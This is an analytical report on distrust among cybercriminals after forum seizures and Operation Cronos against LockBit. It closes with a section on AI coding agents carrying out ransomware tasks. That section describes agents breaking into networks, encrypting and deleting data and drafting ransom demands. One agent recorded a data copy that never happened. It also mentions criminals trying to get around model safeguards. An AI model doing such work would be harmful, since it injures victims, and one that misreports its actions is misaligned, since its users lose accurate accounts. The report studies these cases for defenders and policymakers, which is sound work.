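XSS was still in use six months after the arrest, when Stallman posted there about Ramp's seizure. SC Media's *Major Russian-language cybercrime forum XSS.is shut down, alleged admin arrested* (July 2026) described it as having reappeared with less trust. Gibson's *Darknet forums fragment as observed breach activity rises* (November 2026) reported that Russian-speaking forums had struggled to replace the relationships built around XSS and Ramp. The damage has lasted longer than it did at BreachForums, perhaps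 because XSS had a trusted guarantor to lose.

Old records can also renew fear long after a forum has closed. Police in 14 countries arrested 354 dark web sellers and buyers between May 2025 and October 2026, according to *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026). It isn't clear how many of them police found through seized markets, but anyone whose messages are in a seized database has reason to wonder whether they will be arrested later.

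### Smaller circles

Criminals who fear informants can reduce their risk by dealing with fewer people. If each partner has a 2% chance of exposing a criminal, someone with five partners has about a 10% chance of being exposed, and someone with 50 has about a 64% chance. Cutting the number of partners may protect a criminal better than vetting each one more carefully.

T1erOne, a forum that appeared within weeks of Ramp's seizure, admits only people who can show a record on other forums or pay $450. Police can afford the fee, and they may also control accounts with the required record, since they have seized so many forums. Police investigating the original Silk Road used accounts they had taken over from existing users. An undercover officer without such an account has to build a history slowly, though AI-run personas might reduce the work.

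Strict vetting also keeps out potential affiliates, which is presumably why several ransomware operators still advertise on Rehub, a forum where newcomers need little more than a username and password to join. LockBit and The Gentlemen, another ransomware service, had been there since September 2025, and DragonForce joined on the day Ramp went offline. Qilin advertised on T1erOne instead. These operators evidently differ in how much exposure they'll accept to find recruits.

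Ransomware extortion has become less concentrated, but not smaller. Pogorelec reports that 117 ransomware brands named victims in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the second. The ten most active brands accounted for 49% of the victims, down from 71% in the first quarter, while the total number of victims reached a record 2,830. Attackers working alone were responsible for 6% of Coveware's cases, the same share as the most active named group. Fear of infiltration may have encouraged this fragmentation, but a new brand can also be an existing group that has changed its name.

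Police and researchers lose sight of much of this activity when it leaves the large forums. Rapid7 warns that defenders can no longer rely on watching one dominant site for advertisements and signs of new partnerships. A server holding messages from 50,000 members can produce leads for years, but a private chat among six people may produce none unless one of them talks. That person would probably know more about the other five than most forum members know about each other, but the others would have only a few people to suspect.

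## LockBit and the ransomware market since 2024

Operation Cronos is the clearest attempt yet to attack trust among criminals directly. In this international campaign, led by the National Crime Agency, police secretly infiltrated LockBit and then publicized the infiltration as widely as they could. The agency's *Operation Cronos* attributes a quarter of the previous year's ransomware attacks to LockBit. The agency's director general said police had damaged the capability and, "most notably, the credibility" of the group.

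### A takeover in public

At about 8 p.m. on 19 February 2024, LockBit's dark web sites stopped working. They came back an hour later with a notice that the National Crime Agency controlled them. Police had taken over the servers affiliates used to build and manage their attacks, and had obtained LockBit's source code and more than 1,000 decryption keys. They had also taken down 28 servers belonging to affiliates and frozen over 200 cryptocurrency accounts, according to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*. Police in Poland and Ukraine arrested two people.

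Affiliates who logged in found a personalised message telling them that police had taken control and might be in touch. Police also published a list of affiliates' usernames. Most were common first names, which LockBit seems to have assigned at random, so other criminals could learn little from the list. But each affiliate could recognise his own username and now knew that police could read his chats with victims.

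Police kept the design of LockBit's leak site but replaced the victim listings with press releases, criminal charges and recovery tools. LockBit had used the site to show victims how long they had left to pay. Police used a timer to count down to the exposure of LockBitSupp, the group's spokesman. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that a month earlier, LockBitSupp had offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his real name. He then doubled the offer, which won him some support on the forums.

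When the countdown ended, police didn't name LockBitSupp but hinted that he had been communicating with them. Some forum members thought he had called the police's bluff, but Trend Micro found a Telegram message sent within the hour about "chatter that Lockbit is a snitch". LockBitSupp couldn't easily disprove the hint, and prosecutors later alleged that he had offered to trade information.

Police also tried to undermine victims' trust in LockBit by announcing that it still held data from those who had paid. In May the agency added that some paying victims had received decryption tools that didn't work. It also described an attack on a children's hospital, after which LockBit apologised and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible. In fact he stayed, built 127 more attacks and received several ransoms. The lie gave victims reason to be appalled, but it may have reassured other affiliates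 that LockBit would protect someone who earned money for it.

The seized leak site came back on 5 May with a new countdown. Two days later, police named LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, and Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him. The United States also offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. According to RUSI (2025), British ransomware sanctions aim to expose criminals, make it harder for them to profit and reduce other criminals' trust in their services. The sanctions also create a legal problem for victims, because a company that pays a LockBit ransom may be sending part of it to Khoroshev. Some companies may therefore refuse to pay even if they believe LockBit would keep its word.

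Police used the site again in October 2024 to name Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, a member of the Russian crime group Evil Corp, as a LockBit affiliate, according to the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024).

### From 194 affiliates to 69

The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that police identified 194 affiliates who had used LockBit up to February 2024. Of these, 148 had built attacks, 119 had negotiated with victims and about 80 had apparently received a ransom. Up to 114 had paid thousands to join and never earned anything. By May only 69 affiliates were active, and the average monthly number of LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%.

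The figure of 194 counts everyone who used the service over about 20 months, including 46 people who never built an attack, while the figure of 69 counts those active in the few weeks after the takeover. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users deserted en masse.

LockBitSupp also expelled people himself. Trend Micro reports that he searched affiliates' activity for infiltrators, removed those who had never brought in a ransom, and began demanding a deposit from newcomers. If he removed all 114 who had earned nothing, 80 would have remained, not far above 69. The purge was still a result of Cronos, because he no longer knew which affiliates to trust. But losing a few of his best earners would have hurt him far more than removing people who had earned nothing. The fall in attacks in Britain is better evidence that some of his best earners left, especially as the agency thought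 less skilled affiliates were carrying out the remaining attacks.

Some access brokers were wary of LockBit too. One, dealfixer, advertised access to hacked networks but refused to work with anyone from LockBit. Another opened a claim on Ramp against LockBitSupp over a payment lost in the disruption. But LockBitSupp had trouble with brokers before the police disruption. One had publicly accused him of not paying properly, and the forums Exploit and XSS had banned him. The bans also left him without two of the best places to reassure his affiliates.

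An earlier police operation had helped LockBit recruit. Twenty affiliates joined in December 2023, when the FBI disrupted BlackCat, compared with an average of about ten a month over the previous year and a half. Europol said the infiltration of LockBit lasted months, so these recruits may have fled to a service that police were already watching, as AlphaBay's users did when they moved to Hansa.

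### Old victims on a new site

Trend Micro checked the first 95 victims listed on LockBit's new leak site and found that more than two-thirds came from attacks before Cronos. Others had recently appeared on rivals' sites, mostly BlackCat's. LockBit removed seven listings before anyone could date the attacks, and Trend Micro couldn't verify another 14. If these categories don't overlap, at most about ten of the 95 could be shown to be new LockBit victims.

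One conversation on the site concerned a ransom demand of only $2,800. Trend Micro suggests that the demand came from a minor affiliate who needed money, since LockBitSupp would probably have asked for more.

In a separate check over a longer period, the security company Intel 471 counted 154 claimed victims between the relaunch and 16 May, down from 268 in the same period a year earlier (*Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs*, 2024). At least 48 of the 154 were duplicates of older attacks. Excluding them increases the fall from 43% to 60%, although the earlier total may also have included duplicates. Victims often appear on leak sites weeks or months after an attack, so the full effect may not have been visible by May.

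Meanwhile, other services competed for LockBit's affiliates. Medusa advertised for recruits in late February, offering 70% to 90% of each ransom and round-the-clock support. Between March and April, BlackSuit's monthly victims rose from eight to 20, and Hunters International's rose from 15 to 25. Intel 471 thinks affiliates from LockBit and BlackCat contributed to this growth, but it couldn't track individuals from one service to another.

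### Anyone with $777

LockBit first responded to Cronos by trusting fewer people, but ten months later it began accepting almost anyone. On 19 December 2024 it opened a "lite panel", a version of its control panel, with an advertisement that promised recruits a Lamborghini. Joining took five minutes and cost $777, with no vetting.

On 7 May 2025, a year to the day after police named Khoroshev, somebody broke into LockBit's panel, left the message "Don't do crime CRIME IS BAD xoxo from Prague" and published a database covering mid-December 2024 to 29 April 2025. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues) checked the database against Bitcoin's ledger, forum posts and material the police had released. The paper found 118 victims, 18 of whom had paid a total of about $2.46 million. One payment of around $2.1 million made up 86% of that total.

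Gray and colleagues report that the payment rate fell from 54% before Cronos to 11.5% afterwards. But the 54% is the share of affiliates who were paid (80 of the 148 who built attacks), while the 11.5% is 18 paying victims divided by 156 ransomware copies built for particular companies. The table compares affiliates in both periods.

| | June 2022 to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
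| Affiliate accounts | 194 | 75 |
| Built ransomware | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Received a ransom | About 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

The fall from 41% to 13% is large, but the earlier affiliates had much longer to succeed. If people joined at a steady rate, the average affiliate had about ten months in the first period and a little over two in the second. If each affiliate had a constant 5% chance per month of receiving a first ransom, about 40% would have been paid after ten months and 11% after a little over two. These percentages are close to the actual ones, so affiliates' monthly chance of success may not have fallen.

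The income figures are more convincing. Prosecutors say victims paid LockBit and its affiliates about $500 million in roughly four years, or around $10 million a month. The leaked panel brought in less than $600,000 a month, and under $100,000 excluding its largest payment. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a Chainalysis estimate that the police operation cut LockBit's revenue by almost 80%.

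The panel may not represent the whole group. LockBitSupp dismissed it as an insignificant part of the business, and Castaño and colleagues describe the $777 programme as a side project for scouting new affiliates. LockBit had labelled 62 of the 75 accounts "newbie" and only five "verified". It apparently let almost anyone in and decided later whom to trust, which brought in more recruits but also made it easy for police and researchers to infiltrate.

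Castaño and colleagues infer from similar usernames that at least seven people who were with LockBit before Cronos stayed afterward. The evidence is weak because many of LockBit's earlier usernames were common first names that two people could easily share.

The leak also showed how LockBit could let affiliates collect ransoms without trusting them to hand over its share. Only the operator could unlock a victim's files, and he wouldn't release the decryption tool until he had received his commission. This was about 20% of the ransom and reached him within a day of the victim's payment. An affiliate who kept the operator's share would leave the victim without a working key, which could discourage future victims from paying. But the operator doesn't have this leverage when a victim pays only to keep stolen data private, because that victim doesn't need a key.

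### The second comeback

LockBit returned with version 5.0 of its software in the third quarter of 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported Check Point's suggestion that this might reunite a fragmented ransomware market, but it did so only briefly. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that LockBit listed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and dropped out of the ten most active groups in the third.

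Pogorelec cites researchers who think affiliates may have stayed away because they had formed new partnerships while LockBit was weak. These affiliates might still trust LockBit but have no reason to leave a partner who pays them. Cronos could therefore have had a lasting effect even if it interrupted LockBit only briefly, as long as affiliates had time to build relationships elsewhere. Booter customers, by contrast, could try a new site for $20 and lost little by switching back.

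Unlike LockBit, which declined slowly, Hive never listed another victim after the FBI revealed in January 2023 that it had infiltrated the group. Intel 471 credits the depth of the FBI's access and a well-run announcement. NetWalker and Ragnar Locker also stopped after police operations, though researchers later found strong similarities between NetWalker's software and that of a group called Alpha. A count of closed brands would make Operation Cronos look like a failure, even if the operation cost LockBit most of its income.

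### More victims and more brands

Removing LockBit from the top of the market didn't make the market smaller. The security company Check Point counts the victims that ransomware groups name on their leak sites. The first two rows below come from Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025*, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) and Davison's account of the latest figures. The last two rows are derived from the first two.

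| | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed victims | 1,592 | 2,122 | 2,830 |
| Share of the ten most active groups | 56% | 71% | 49% |
| Victims of those ten groups | About 890 | About 1,510 | About 1,390 |
| Victims of all other groups | About 700 | About 620 | About 1,440 |

The top ten groups lost share during 2026 mainly because smaller groups grew. Between the first and third quarters, the number of victims listed by the top ten fell by about 8%, while the number listed by all other groups more than doubled. Qilin, the largest brand, listed 338 victims in the first quarter and 366 in the third, so affiliates were still willing to work for a well-known name. The Gentlemen ranked second in the third quarter with 339.

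Of the 117 brands active in the third quarter, 42 had never claimed a victim before. Some soon faded. A group called Orova, for example, listed 35 victims in August and two in September.

The ransomware market was split among many groups in late 2025, concentrated in a few in early 2026 and split again by the autumn. Operation Cronos, a single police operation in February 2024, can't easily explain all of these changes. If it had made criminals lastingly suspicious of big brands, affiliates would probably not have crowded back into them two years later.

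Coveware's cases, which include companies whose names never reached a leak site, were spread just as widely among groups. The Gentlemen had the largest share of any named group, at only 6%, the same as lone operators. The average payment fell by 45% in the third quarter to about $1 million, while the median rose by 167%. Coveware attributes this to attackers demanding more from medium-sized companies while large ones had become less willing to pay millions.

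### What leak sites leave out

Extortion groups have an incentive to exaggerate on their leak sites, because a long list of victims frightens the next one and attracts affiliates. LockBit's recycled victims are the best-documented example. In one newer case, DeadLock published most of its victims in a single batch in July 2026, and they apparently came from older attacks.

The sites also omit many real victims. LockBit's leaked panel recorded 118 victims, but the group's public site named 39 organisations. Groups generally publish a victim's name to pressure it to pay, so a company that pays quickly may never appear. If the share of victims who pay before being listed fell from 40% to 20%, the same 1,000 victims would produce 800 listings instead of 600, a rise of a third. Some of the recent growth in listings could therefore be because fewer victims are paying.

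Different trackers also get different totals. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) gives a count of 2,627 by Comparitech, a technology research site, while *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) puts the total at almost 3,000. These differences are too small to cast doubt on the rise, but they matter when a group's rank changes only slightly. The number of brands is an even less certain measure of the number of criminals, because a crew can use several names or share one with other crews.

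### Did attackers earn less?

Payments are harder to fake than victims' names because Bitcoin's ledger records them. According to The Record, Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments to ransomware groups for 2025 and expected the total to reach about $900 million as it identified more. Chainalysis later raised its 2024 figure from $813 million to $892 million.

These revisions make it unclear whether income fell in 2025. The first estimate for 2025 is 8% below the revised total for 2024, but slightly above the first estimate for 2024. Income most likely stayed roughly level, after falling the year before. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, so attackers received 30% to 40% less per claimed victim.

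Chainalysis also reports that the share of victims who paid fell to 28% in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives earlier rates of 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024. The 2025 rate isn't far above the 20% or so among Coveware's recent cases. It will probably rise as Chainalysis finds more payments, and extortionists' claims may have inflated the number of victims. The median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000.

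Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* quotes Chainalysis calling the trend "a major win against the ransomware ecosystem", because attackers now do more work for less money. That supports the hopeful reading of the past two years, in which police made LockBit's name a liability, other criminals became warier of large brands, and victims learned that promises to delete data were unreliable.

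The less hopeful reading is that police scattered the attackers without stopping them. *India among top 10 ransomware hit nations in Q3 2025 says CheckPoint* reports Check Point's argument that police mainly target infrastructure and core groups, so affiliates move or start new groups and the number of attacks soon recovers. Check Point's data showed 520 to 540 victims a month at the time. A year later the average was 943. Tim Mitchell of the security company Secureworks told Computer Weekly that, as a result of Cronos, affiliates had moved to new schemes or begun working independently.

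Both readings could be right, since one is mainly about income and the other about attacks. But they disagree over whether distrust made crime less profitable, as the hopeful reading holds, or only changed whom criminals worked with.

In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose judging police operations by their severity, scope, duration and the signal they send, and separating effects on one group from effects on the whole market. They also warn against confusing publicity with impact. By these standards, there is good evidence that Cronos damaged LockBit, but much poorer evidence that it weakened the wider market.

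No published study isolates the effect of distrust, even for LockBit. Police seized servers, made arrests, handed out decryption keys and humiliated the operator within a few days, so any of these could have reduced attacks. Sanctions followed less than three months later. In the wider market, BlackCat and RansomHub closed during the same period, and companies got better at restoring their files. AI may also have made it easier for criminals to attack alone. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* attributes divisions among Russian-speaking criminals partly to mistrust and partly to control by the Russian state. That control would have given them reason to be cautious even without Operation Cronos.

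Police may already have the records needed for a better answer. They know which affiliates worked for LockBit before February 2024 and some of the addresses where those affiliates received ransoms. Investigators could check how many were still being paid a year later, and whether those who moved to another service earned less. They could also compare how victims' willingness to pay for the deletion of data changed for LockBit and for its rivals. A larger fall for LockBit would suggest that the seized files had damaged victims' trust in LockBit specifically, although investigators would have to rule out sanctions as the cause.

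Even a clear fall in criminals' income wouldn't necessarily mean less harm. A hospital that refuses to pay may still lose the use of its computers for weeks, and attackers who earn less from each victim may attack more of them.

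## Which affiliate tasks AI agents now do

An attacker who trusts no potential partner can work alone but must do the whole job. An affiliate's work has seven main parts: choosing a target, getting into its network, moving through it, stealing data, deploying the ransomware, negotiating with the victim and cashing out the ransom. Since August 2025, AI and security companies have described several attacks in which agents did some of this work.

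Criminals can also use AI without handing over any of these tasks, for example by asking a chatbot to fix some code. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a report for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu calls an attack AI-generated if a model writes the malware, and AI-assisted if people build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, the model writes the commands, reads the results and decides what to try next.

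### Who did what in six cases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an early case in an August 2025 threat report. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped to break in, chose which data to take and worked out how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of encrypting the victims' files.

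In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack that an agent ran from end to end. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent got into one machine, moved from there to a database server, encrypted part of its contents, deleted other databases and left a ransom note. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for whoever was behind the attack.

The other four cases involve known ransomware groups. Sophos found that Aur0ra, a group that appeared in April 2026, had used agents inside its victims' networks (Markovic, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, 2026). Bitdefender investigated an attack by a 3AM affiliate on a group of British schools. The security company CloudSEK examined a server that a Rhysida affiliate had left open to the internet (IntelFusions, *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent*,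 2026). SOCRadar found a similar server belonging to affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen (The Hacker News, *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions*, 2026).

In the table, "agent" means that software carried out the task, usually after a person had set the goal.

| Task | Anthropic's case | JadePuffer | Aur0ra | 3AM | Rhysida affiliate | INC and The Gentlemen |
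|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Both | Person | Person | Not reported | Person, with research by agent | Person |
| Getting in | Both | Agent, but source of one password unknown | Person | Not reported | Both | Agent, with a person approving steps |
| Moving through the network | Both | Agent | Agent | Probably both | Unclear | Agent, with a person approving steps |
| Stealing data | Both | Agent said it had, but no proof | Agent collected passwords; other theft not reported | Not reported | Unclear | Agent, with a person approving steps |
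| Deploying ransomware | None used | Agent | Person | Not reported | Unclear | Unclear |
| Negotiating | Agent wrote demands; talks not reported | Agent wrote note; talks not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cashing out | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Agents appear most often in the middle of an attack. The bottom two rows are nearly empty, perhaps because of where investigators looked. Most had found a server or logs from the break-in, and a careful criminal would keep his Bitcoin wallet and his chats with victims somewhere else.

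### Choosing targets and getting in

People still made the most important decision at this stage. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) cites the security company NCC Group as saying that even in the JadePuffer case, people chose the target and set up the equipment. "End to end" therefore describes only what happened after someone had given the agent a target.

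JadePuffer's agent also logged in to the database server with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it find. Clark says the password's origin is unknown. The agent may have found it out of Sysdig's view, but a person may equally have stolen it or bought it from an access broker, then given it to the agent. If a person supplied the password, the agent would not have done one of the hardest parts of an affiliate's job.

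The Aur0ra attackers broke in themselves, then gave the agents logins, targets and objectives. *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports that a Gambit Security study of attacks on ten victims in April and May 2026 found the same arrangement. Gambit spells the group's name Aurora.

The Rhysida affiliate used an agent earlier, and most of the operation's attempts failed. IntelFusions reports that it scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw without a confirmed success, built an attack tool but found no suitable target for it, and tried lists of passwords without getting a working login. Every confirmed break-in relied on an ordinary lapse, such as a leaked password, a default password or software that the victim hadn't updated, as ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* also notes.

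The agent may still have been useful despite this record, because a person doing all that unsuccessful work by hand might have given up or never reached the few organisations where something worked. One of those was probably a state court in Brazil, which Rhysida named as a victim in November. CloudSEK thinks this affiliate is the most likely source of the breach.

Agents seem to help most with breaking into systems when the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes Bissa scanner, an operation that compromised more than 900 organisations and used Claude Code to help collect logins. Panwar, writing for CloudSEK, describes a Chinese-speaking criminal who ran a fleet of coding agents as a hacking crew and combined opportunistic attacks across the internet with targeted thefts from cryptocurrency companies. Neither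 was a ransomware attack, but access brokers could sell logins collected this way.

### Inside the network

The best evidence of agents working with little supervision comes from this stage. Sophos recovered records of the Aur0ra attackers' work with Cursor, a commercial coding assistant. According to Markovic, the agents mapped victims' networks, looked for passwords and moved from machine to machine with little input. In some networks they gained administrator control of the whole system, and three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site.

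The attackers still stepped in at times, telling one agent to work more quietly and asking another to look for the victim's backup servers. An experienced criminal might give a junior colleague similar instructions, and an operator who didn't know why backups matter probably wouldn't have thought to ask.

Gambit gives a less favorable account of the agents, reporting that most commands did not achieve their purpose the first time and the agent had to revise them. Some eventually worked, while others produced only a report of what the agent had tried.

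A high failure rate matters less when another attempt takes almost no time or money. If each attempt takes a minute and has a 20% chance of working, an agent has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten minutes, assuming the attempts are independent. An agent that keeps misunderstanding the same problem will do worse. Each failure also gives the victim's security staff another chance to notice.

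Bitdefender inferred from this pattern of quick retries that an agent was involved in the 3AM attack. Baciu looked at nine retries and found that the attacker took between 40 and 101 seconds each time, whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite. A person would probably need longer for a rewrite. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task, which suggests that a person chose each task and left the retries to a model. The commands also contained the kind of mistakes a model makes when it writes from memory instead of consulting the manual.

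However, Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used or whether somebody was copying commands and results back and forth by hand. Nine retries are a small sample, and a skilled person with prepared scripts could also make a large change quickly. The 3AM case is therefore weaker evidence than the Aur0ra records, which include instructions from the attackers to the agents.

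The affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen supervised their agents more closely. SOCRadar calls their method "AI-executed, human-approved". A person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, and the agent did the rest. The server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions, so this supervision must have taken a lot of time. The Hacker News gives an estimate of 62 targeted organisations. The group also used AI to keep track of victims, stolen passwords and the progress of each attack.

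Keeping track is hard because an agent starts each new session without remembering the last one. The Rhysida affiliate kept handover files in Russian to paste into the next session. The files listed the target, the access the agent already had and the rules it had to follow, including one against testing stolen logins without permission. IntelFusions reports that CloudSEK found a separate project folder for each victim, with files for the task, the known facts and the progress so far.

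This affiliate had evidently made the agent a fairly dependable assistant for long projects, but he had to write down much of what a human partner would have remembered.

### Theft, encryption and the ransom

Clark counted more than 600 separate, purposeful commands or scripts from JadePuffer's agent. When one login failed, the agent worked out a likely cause and sent a correction within 31 seconds.

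The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a random key and deleted the originals, but it failed to save or send the key, which it displayed only once. According to Clark, the victim can't recover the records even by paying.

The agent handled the failed login well because the server returned an error. Losing the key produced no error, so the encryption appeared to have worked. Agents may be much better at tasks that give immediate feedback, such as logging in, than at tasks whose consequences appear days later, such as saving a key that a victim will pay for. An affiliate using LockBit's panel probably would not have lost the key, because the operator's system controlled the decryption tool.

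The ransom demand may have been faulty too. The note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in documentation for programmers, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. If so, a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger. But the address works and has received about 46 bitcoins in 737 transactions, and the attacker might control it. Clark couldn't tell which explanation was right.

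The agent also wrote in its notes that it had copied the data to another server before deleting the databases. Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. A criminal who relied on those notes might threaten to publish the data without knowing that he didn't have it.

Sysdig saw only part of the attack, because it reconstructed events from commands that passed through the first machine. That machine was probably a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted for the agent to read. Sysdig therefore had an unusually detailed record of what the agent did, but no record of what its owner had told it to do. *The Ransomware That Runs Itself* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the same attacker later returned with a second ransomware program, ENCFORGE.

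The Aur0ra attackers deployed their ransomware themselves. They had good reason to, because encryption reveals the attack and a mistake at that point can waste weeks of work. An agent that loses the decryption key also damages the group's reputation with future victims.

None of these accounts describes an agent bargaining with a victim over several days or laundering a ransom. In Anthropic's account, the agent wrote the demands and suggested the sums, which is part of a negotiator's job. Language models can hold a conversation, so negotiation may be missing from the evidence because investigators didn't see the chats. By contrast, laundering the ransom still requires someone who won't steal the money.

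### What 97,895 forum threads show

If agents were changing cybercrime as a whole, criminals should be discussing and selling them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of this in CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched for words such as "AI", "Claude" and "prompt", and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025.

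The researchers first used a program to sort the threads into 122 topics. They judged 11 of these to be about AI, and those topics never contained more than 100 threads a month. But the program missed many threads. When they checked it against one forum's AI sections, they found it had assigned no topic to 43.7% of the threads.

They therefore also read 3,203 threads themselves. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics, and used an AI model to pick the remaining 2,603, which seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. One researcher read more than 20,000 other discussions.

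The threads the model picked were longer and more obviously relevant than the others. On their own, they would have given what Hughes and colleagues call a wholly misleading picture, because coding with AI was a fairly small part of what members discussed. The randomly chosen threads showed far more common uses, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts and deceiving people in romance scams.

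The study found that AI had caused little disruption to hacking itself up to the end of 2025. Skilled members used AI much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets, mostly for ordinary programming. Beginners got little from it and did better with scripts other people had written. Chatbots advertised as criminal versions of ChatGPT attracted many requests for free access but very few reports of success, and the apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. Members also complained that ways around the safeguards of mainstream models rarely worked for more than a week.

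The findings on logistics bear most directly on an affiliate's work. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents for running criminal businesses, and no market in agents that set up servers, manage booters or networks of infected computers, or cash out the proceeds. They argue that if such agents worked well, members would by now be selling them, or at least sharing guides. Booters and ransomware both spread this way.

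The researchers then extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads, because AI use seemed to change in January. From then on, forum members adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing, but they still used it mainly for general programming. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get good results without expertise, and others finished a project with AI's help, then found that nobody would pay for it. Some members discussed agents, but mostly for dull maintenance work and running bots.

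Interest seems to have grown quickly. The extended collection had 175,290 threads, 77,395 more than the first, or about 11,000 a month over the added seven months compared with about 2,600 a month before. Some of the increase may come from changes in the collection's coverage, and a search term as broad as "model" brings in many irrelevant threads. Even so, a study that stopped in December 2025 would have missed an important change.

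Hughes and colleagues nevertheless found no evidence of major structural disruption to hacking up to mid-2026. They advise governments and companies not to panic.

### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Security companies choose which cases to publish, and an attack in which an agent took over a network is more newsworthy than a hundred in which people did everything. These companies also sell protection against the threats they describe, and Hughes and colleagues warn that the companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Claims about how much an agent did by itself can be particularly hard to check. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that agents had done most of the work in an espionage campaign, outside researchers disputed the claim.

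The published cases also over-represent careless criminals. The Rhysida affiliate, the affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen, and the criminal Panwar describes had all left their servers open to anyone who found them. Careless criminals may rely on agents more than skilled ones do, which would make the cases overstate how much affiliates use agents. But skilled attackers who run agents on well-protected machines may never appear in such reports, which would make the cases understate it. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

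The forum study has the opposite weakness because it covers places anyone can join and misses invitation-only forums, private chats and closed groups. Ransomware affiliates are especially likely to be missing, since few forums allow ransomware services to advertise and some groups avoid strangers. An affiliate with a profitable method also has little reason to explain it to thousands of competitors.

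The disagreement is also partly due to timing. The forum data ended nine days after Sysdig published its report on JadePuffer. The 3AM attack took place in September, and the Rhysida affiliate was still breaking into networks in October.

The lack of a market for criminal agents is weak evidence that criminals rarely use agents, because they seem to do well enough with ordinary ones. Aur0ra used Cursor, and both the Rhysida affiliate and the affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen used OpenCode, a coding agent. OpenCode is free to download, so nobody can make much money by reselling it. Hughes and colleagues found that when forum members asked for bots that could browse online shops, others generally told them to use mainstream companies' agents.

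The lack of shared guides is better evidence for the study's conclusion. A free tool still takes skill to use, and forum members like to show off their skills. If hundreds of them had learned to run attacks with agents before July 2026, some would surely have boasted about it.

Both kinds of evidence may be accurate. A small number of professional attackers could be handing much of their work to agents while the far larger number of people on open forums use AI for spam, scams and ordinary code. New techniques would then appear in a study of forums only after they had spread from the professionals to forum users, as rented ransomware did.

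### How much of the trade is automated?

By late 2026, agents had clearly done substantial work inside victims' networks for several ransomware groups. But Sophos, Gambit and CloudSEK each published an analysis of Aur0ra, and counting these as three separate discoveries would exaggerate how widely agents have spread. Markovic says that Gambit and CloudSEK apparently worked from the same exposed server. CloudSEK's analysis, summarised in *Ransomware Hacker Uses AI to Plan Cyberattacks Against More Than 20 Organizations* by Cyber Security News, covers one affiliate who gained access to 17 organisations between April and July, four of which appeared on the leak site.

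Nobody knows what share of attacks involves an agent. Excluding the Rhysida affiliate, whose victims are hard to count, attackers in the table's cases targeted roughly 100 organisations over more than a year. That is less than 4% of the 2,830 victims that ransomware groups listed in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and some of the 100 probably escaped serious harm. The percentage mainly reflects how seldom investigators see an attacker's own records, so it is neither an estimate of agents' share of attacks nor an upper limit on it.

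NCC Group counted 894 listed ransomware victims in July 2026, up 22% from June and the highest monthly total of the year to that point, Campus Technology reports. Agents may have contributed to the increase, but it isn't proof that they did, because listings were already rising before most of these cases, and new ransomware brands and lower payment rates can also raise the count.

There is also no good measure of how much an agent helps. A useful comparison would count how many networks affiliates of similar skill took over in a month with and without agents. The closest evidence is Sophos's finding that three victims whose networks the agents had taken over later appeared on the leak site. That doesn't show what the agents added, because we don't know how many networks the same people would have taken over without them.

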